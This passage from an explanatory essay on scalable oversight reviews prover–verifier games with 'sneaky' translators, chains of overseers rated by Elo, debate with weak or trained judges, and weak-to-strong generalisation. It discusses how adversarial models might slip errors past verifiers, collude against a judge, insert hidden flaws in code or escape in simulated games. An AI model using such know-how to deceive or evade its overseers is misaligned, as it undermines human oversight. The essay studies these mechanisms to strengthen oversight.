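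Whether the tax is gone therefore depends on how easy the translations are to check, and Kim and Lee did not run a human study. They report that the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing wrong answers. The low figure for the original game may also exaggerate the tax, since Kim and Lee suggest that the prover in their reproduction may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its proof.

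The practical reward has another weakness. The translator writes four versions at a time, and v′ is a version's score after rescaling all four scores to have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Translation | Faithful, solver right | Faithful, solver wrong | Sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not fit its role | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Fits, with v′ at or below 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Fits, with v′ above 0 | v′ | −v′ | v′ |

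The middle column is meant to discourage convincing translations of wrong answers. But none of the four rescaled scores can exceed about 1.7, so the penalty for a convincing translation of a wrong answer is at most about 1.7, while the penalty for an unconvincing one is always 2. For a wrong answer, the faithful translator therefore gets the highest reward by sounding slightly more convincing than average. It gets no reward for making the solver's mistake easy to see, so the verifier has to find the mistake without its help.

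### A stronger solver and the same reader

Separating the solver from the translator changes which capability gaps matter. In OpenAI's design, a stronger prover widens the gap with the verifier, which may shift the range of suitable verifier sizes and the legibility tax. In the decoupled design, only the translator's text has to be checkable, so a developer could replace the solver with a far stronger one and retrain only the translator and the verifier.

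This moves some of the difficulty to a new gap in ability between solver and translator. Kim and Lee did not test this gap, because their solver and translator began as the same model. A much stronger solver might skip steps that the translator can't reconstruct. The translator and its sneaky role would then have to grow too, or the verifier would reject correct answers that the translator had failed to explain. The accuracy table would not show these rejections, because it counts correct answers whether or not the verifier accepts them. A more informative figure would be the share of problems where the answer is right and a reader can confirm it.

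One of Kim and Lee's samples shows how a translation can become less useful for checking a solution. In the library problem, the solver's working and the first translation both include the final addition, 42 + 126 = 168. The eighth-round translation omits it, although the prompt asks for an explanation of every step. This is a single example, but people and models in *Critical or Compliant?* found omissions the hardest errors to detect.

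"Faithful" here means only that the translator's final answer matches the solver's. The translator could replace the solver's argument with a different one and still get the full reward for faithfulness. This does no harm when checking an answer, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But it matters if a supervisor wants to know why the solver chose an answer, for example whether a plan serves an unstated purpose.

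Reading the solver's raw working may not settle that question either. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people solutions to grade-school math problems by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced a marked one. An earlier sentence counted as an influence if deleting it changed what the model wrote in the marked sentence. Although people could follow the arithmetic, they chose correctly only 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The test covers only single sentences in easy problems, where deleting a filler phrase can change the next remark without affecting the mathematics.

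## Can a wide gap be narrowed or crossed in steps?

When a supervisor is too weak for the system it oversees, developers can place overseers of intermediate strength between the two or train the supervisor. Extra rebuttals and word limits, which Kenton and colleagues tried, make the gap harder to exploit but don't change its size.

### A chain of overseers

In the scheme Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, until the chain reaches the system the developer wants to use.

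The estimate of how often such a chain would succeed uses a general Elo rating for each model and separate ratings for how well it plays overseer and adversary in particular games. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model rated 400 points below its opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%. The game ratings come from matches between 15 models, each of which played both roles.

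Engels and colleagues expect a model's game rating to depend on its general rating in three stages. A model below some minimum can't play the game, so small improvements don't help. Above the minimum, its game rating rises steadily with its general rating. Eventually it plays as well as the game allows and stops improving, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe, who always draw. All three stages appeared in a game where players take turns counting up by one to four numbers and the first to say 21 wins. The calculation for chains uses only the middle stage, where each role's game rating rises in a straight line with general rating.

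Suppose both lines rise by one point for every point of general rating. Let Δ be the general gap between the first overseer and the final system, and n the number of equal steps. Let A be the overseer's advantage, meaning its lead in game rating over an adversary with the same general rating. Every step has to succeed, so the formula for the whole chain becomes

p(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

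The table applies this to a gap of 1,200 points.

| Steps | General gap at each step | Chain succeeds, even game (A = 0) | Chain succeeds, A = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 600 | 0.09% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 400 | 0.08% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 200 | 0.02% | 19.2% |
| 12 | 100 | 0.0005% | 14.0% |

Dividing a gap into shorter steps makes each step easier but adds more steps that can fail. Engels and colleagues show that in an even game, the extra failures always outweigh the benefit, so a single step is best. If the overseer has an advantage, intermediate steps can help a great deal, up to a certain number. As the advantage becomes very large, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, where Δ is the size of the gap, or one step for about every 174 points.

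A chain therefore can't fix a method that favours the adversary, because a chain works by repeating a game that an overseer would usually win against an equally strong system.

### Debate at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues applied the calculation to debate and three other games, using the slopes they had measured. The table gives the success rate at a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game.

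| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after two models argue for opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, identify the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw that a model has inserted into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

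Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest of the four percentages, but its overseer is also the most likely to be right by guessing. A judge choosing at random between two answers would be right 50% of the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The odds of guessing correctly are different in the other games, which makes the four percentages hard to compare. The slopes are better evidence for debate, because stronger judges did better on three of the four question sets, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. On the fourth set, yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, neither side's rating changed much.

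These slopes also affect how many steps a chain of debate judges should have. If debaters' ratings didn't change as they got stronger, the first judge would have the same chance against the final system as against any intermediate one. Extra steps would only add chances to fail, so the formula would give one step as optimal. In their summary of the work, Engels and colleagues report that the optimal number of steps rises with the gap in every game except Backdoor Code. That can be true of debate only if debaters become at least slightly harder to judge as they get stronger.

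An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose each point of general rating adds one point to a judge's game rating but only 0.2 to a debater's, and a judge and debater at the starting level have equal game ratings. If the gap in general rating is 400 points, one step succeeds 39% of the time and two steps 29%. If it is 2,000 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 23%. A developer whose debaters improve this slowly would have little reason to add an intermediate judge for a 400-point gap.

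### What the calculation leaves out

Engels and colleagues measured single games and multiplied the results instead of running a chain. This assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next. They note that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors accumulate or shrink.

Suppose two steps each succeed 80% of the time. If they are independent, the chain succeeds 64% of the time. If both steps always fail together, for instance because every overseer fails on the same few problems, the chain succeeds 80% of the time. If they never fail together, it succeeds 60% of the time. Assuming independence can therefore underestimate or overestimate the chain's success rate.

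A more worrying dependence arises when a step appears to succeed but leaves a small flaw in the new model. The formula still uses the rating that model would have as a fully trustworthy overseer trying its best. If the flaw lowers its success rate at the next step from 80% to 60%, the chain's success rate falls from 64% to 48%. But a later overseer might also discover and correct an earlier failure, a possibility the formula leaves out because any failed step ends the chain.

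When a judge wins a game by picking the right answer to a factual question, that doesn't make the debaters fit to judge other models. To build a real chain, a developer would have to train a model on many such verdicts and then establish that it was trustworthy, and the games measure neither step.

Several other assumptions probably make the chain look better than it would be:

- Engels and colleagues prompted the adversaries to deceive and did not train them to do it. They acknowledge that this may understate what an adversarial model could do.
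- The calculation assumes that overseers keep improving along a straight line. An overseer that reached its ceiling early would gain nothing from a higher general rating, while the adversary might keep improving.
- The two debaters always oppose each other. Advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.
- The success rate covers one passage through the chain. If a developer had to repeat the process 100 times and each attempt succeeded 99% of the time, all of them would succeed only 37% of the time.

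The 400-point figures are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so no pair in the experiment was more than 274 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest adversaries barely won half their games against the weakest overseers. The low success rate for that game comes from extending a steep line beyond the range of the models tested.

### Verifier sizes as model generations

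A developer who wanted a chain would probably use existing models, most obviously its own older ones. Kenton and colleagues say development could naturally proceed with each generation of models judging the next during training.

Kirchner and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much older than the prover a verifier could be. Their method worked when the verifier had between 1/1,000 and about 1/63 of the prover's pretraining compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. If both models were among the largest of their time, a verifier with 1/r of the prover's compute would be log(r)/log(5) years older, or about 2.6 to 4.3 years for this range.

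For a prover trained in October 2026, that means a verifier from between mid-2022 and early 2024. The older end of this range predates ChatGPT. A model from 2022 might still follow grade-school maths, which Kirchner and colleagues tested, but it would be poor at following the research mathematics that current models produce.

The conversion also uses compute to measure strength, which has become less reliable. Epoch AI says that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is more capable. Much of a model's ability now comes from better methods and from reinforcement learning after pretraining. An old model lacks these improvements, so it is likely to be weaker than a small model trained today with the same compute. The OpenAI verifiers came from the same family as the prover, so they are more like small modern models than old large ones.

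A judge model from a year earlier would have about a fifth of the new model's compute. That gap is far narrower than any that worked in OpenAI's main experiment, and it falls in the untested range between 1/63 and equal compute. The previous generation might therefore be too strong to serve as the verifier in prover–verifier training. In debate, there is no reason to use a weak judge, because the aim is only to reach the right verdict.

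Kenton and colleagues' experiment supports the proposal only for a small gap. Their debaters and judge came from the same generation, and the debate-trained proposer's accuracy peaked only eight percentage points above the judge's unaided accuracy. A new generation can improve by much more than that on tasks its predecessor could barely attempt.

Always using the previous generation also creates a chain, with one handover for each new model. If each handover independently had a 95% chance of success, ten handovers would all succeed about 60% of the time.

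### Training the judge

A developer can also keep the weak judge and teach it to make better use of debates. The online forum post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports such an experiment, in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a test covering subjects such as maths, chemistry, law and history. Each has ten possible answers, and the researchers kept the correct one and the wrong one that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found most plausible. Two copies of a model then debated for three turns, each defending one answer. The researchers fine-tuned each judge on 500 debates labelled with the correct answer and tested it on 1,000 others. For comparison, they trained a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without the debates.

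| Judge | Blind | Debaters as strong as the judge | GPT-4o debaters | GPT-4o debaters, best of four replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.75% | 73.15% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.65% | 79.25% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 82.85% | – | – |

In the last column, the debaters wrote four versions of each reply and GPT-4o chose the best. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from debates between models of its own strength, but it gained 4 to 6 points from debates between stronger models. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 could not beat the blind judge with any of the debaters.

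There is little evidence for one reader's interpretation that the weak judge had learned to rely on the debates but GPT-4o, which judged copies of itself, had not. GPT-4o's gain of about 3 points was not statistically significant, but it was less than a point smaller than GPT-3.5's gain from ordinary GPT-4o debates. GPT-4o mini gained 4.65 points from debaters no stronger than itself, and replacing them with GPT-4o added only 1.6 points more. A gap between debaters and judge seems to have been necessary for GPT-3.5 to benefit from debate, but not for GPT-4o mini.

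Much of the original gap also remained after training. A GPT-3.5 judge with the best debates was still 4.6 points less accurate than a blind GPT-4o judge.

### What the judge learns

The blind judge had practised on the same questions, so the gain from debate can't come from familiarity with the subjects or the format. The trained judge must have learned something about how the arguments relate to the truth. For example, it might learn that a debater defending a false answer often fails to answer a direct challenge, and give that failure more weight.

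What a judge learns in training may be specific to the debaters it has heard. One reader worried that GPT-3.5 was most accurate with GPT-4o's debates simply because it had trained on them, and did worse with weaker debaters because their arguments were less familiar. The experimenter replied that training a separate judge on each model's debates gave roughly the same relation between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy. That answers the objection for these models, but each judge had still trained on the debaters it was judging. When the researchers trained judges on a mixture of debaters, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the method failed, and they presume that the judges learned to ignore the debates. A developer may therefore have to retrain the judge for every new generation of debaters.

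Each round of retraining needs questions with known answers, because the judge learns by comparing its verdicts with the truth. If a developer used the judge's own verdicts as labels, training would reinforce its errors. The verifier in prover–verifier training also needs known answers. These are scarcest for the questions where a judge most needs help. The researchers first tried GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but debate failed to help untrained judges and there were too few questions to train one.

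A trained judge might also reach high accuracy by trusting the stronger model. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a judge that believes whatever answer a model chooses to defend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of grade-school maths problems, so this judge would be right just as often, but it would reward the model equally for lying and for telling the truth.

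To detect this, they measure how much better the model does by arguing for the true answer:

agent score difference = log p_true − log p_false.

p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. For a judge that believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

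The MMLU-Pro judges could not have succeeded by simply trusting one debater, because two copies of the same model defended opposite answers. A judge trained on debates between a proposer and a critic could succeed by trusting the proposer. If the proposer were right on 90% of the training problems, the judge could reach 90% accuracy by accepting every solution, without learning to use the critic. A developer would need to include enough wrong solutions in the training set to make that strategy fail.

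The debaters in the MMLU-Pro experiment did not learn from the judge's verdicts, so the experiment doesn't test whether a trained judge resists debaters who search for its remaining errors. Repeatedly updating the judge as the debaters change might help. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than such updates to keep working as models improve, because the stronger model helps the judge. Debate and judge updates can be combined, as long as someone can supply the correct answers.

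### Using a trained judge to train the stronger model

Researchers studying weak-to-strong generalisation try to make a limited supply of answers go further. They have a weak model label examples, train a stronger model on those labels, and test whether the stronger model becomes more accurate than its teacher. It may if the labels bring out knowledge it already has and it doesn't learn to copy the teacher's mistakes.

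Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, add debate to the teacher's training. Their procedure has three stages:

1. The strong model debates the training examples, and its arguments become additional context for them.
2. The weak model trains on these examples with the true labels.
3. The weak model labels further examples, and the strong model trains on the labels.

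"Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports that debate helped a weak model extract trustworthy information from an untrustworthy strong model. The arguments could be long, and several weak models combined made better use of them than one did. Using debate and several weak models together improved the strong model's results on language tasks that OpenAI had used to study weak-to-strong generalisation.

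*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a simpler method for science questions. Two auxiliary models debate whether a proposed answer is correct, and the weak model reads their final explanations and labels the answer. The strong model trains on these labels. Lang and colleagues also use debate before labelling, to make the weak model a better teacher.

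Lang and colleagues' method needs true labels only to train the weak model, so a developer could train it on questions people can answer and let it label the rest. This resembles one link in a chain of overseers, except that the supervised system helps train its own supervisor. Debate offers some protection against misleading arguments, but if both debaters share a blind spot, neither will point out the errors it causes, and the weak model may pass those errors back to the strong one in its labels. Adding more weak models might not help, because they would all have learned from the same arguments.
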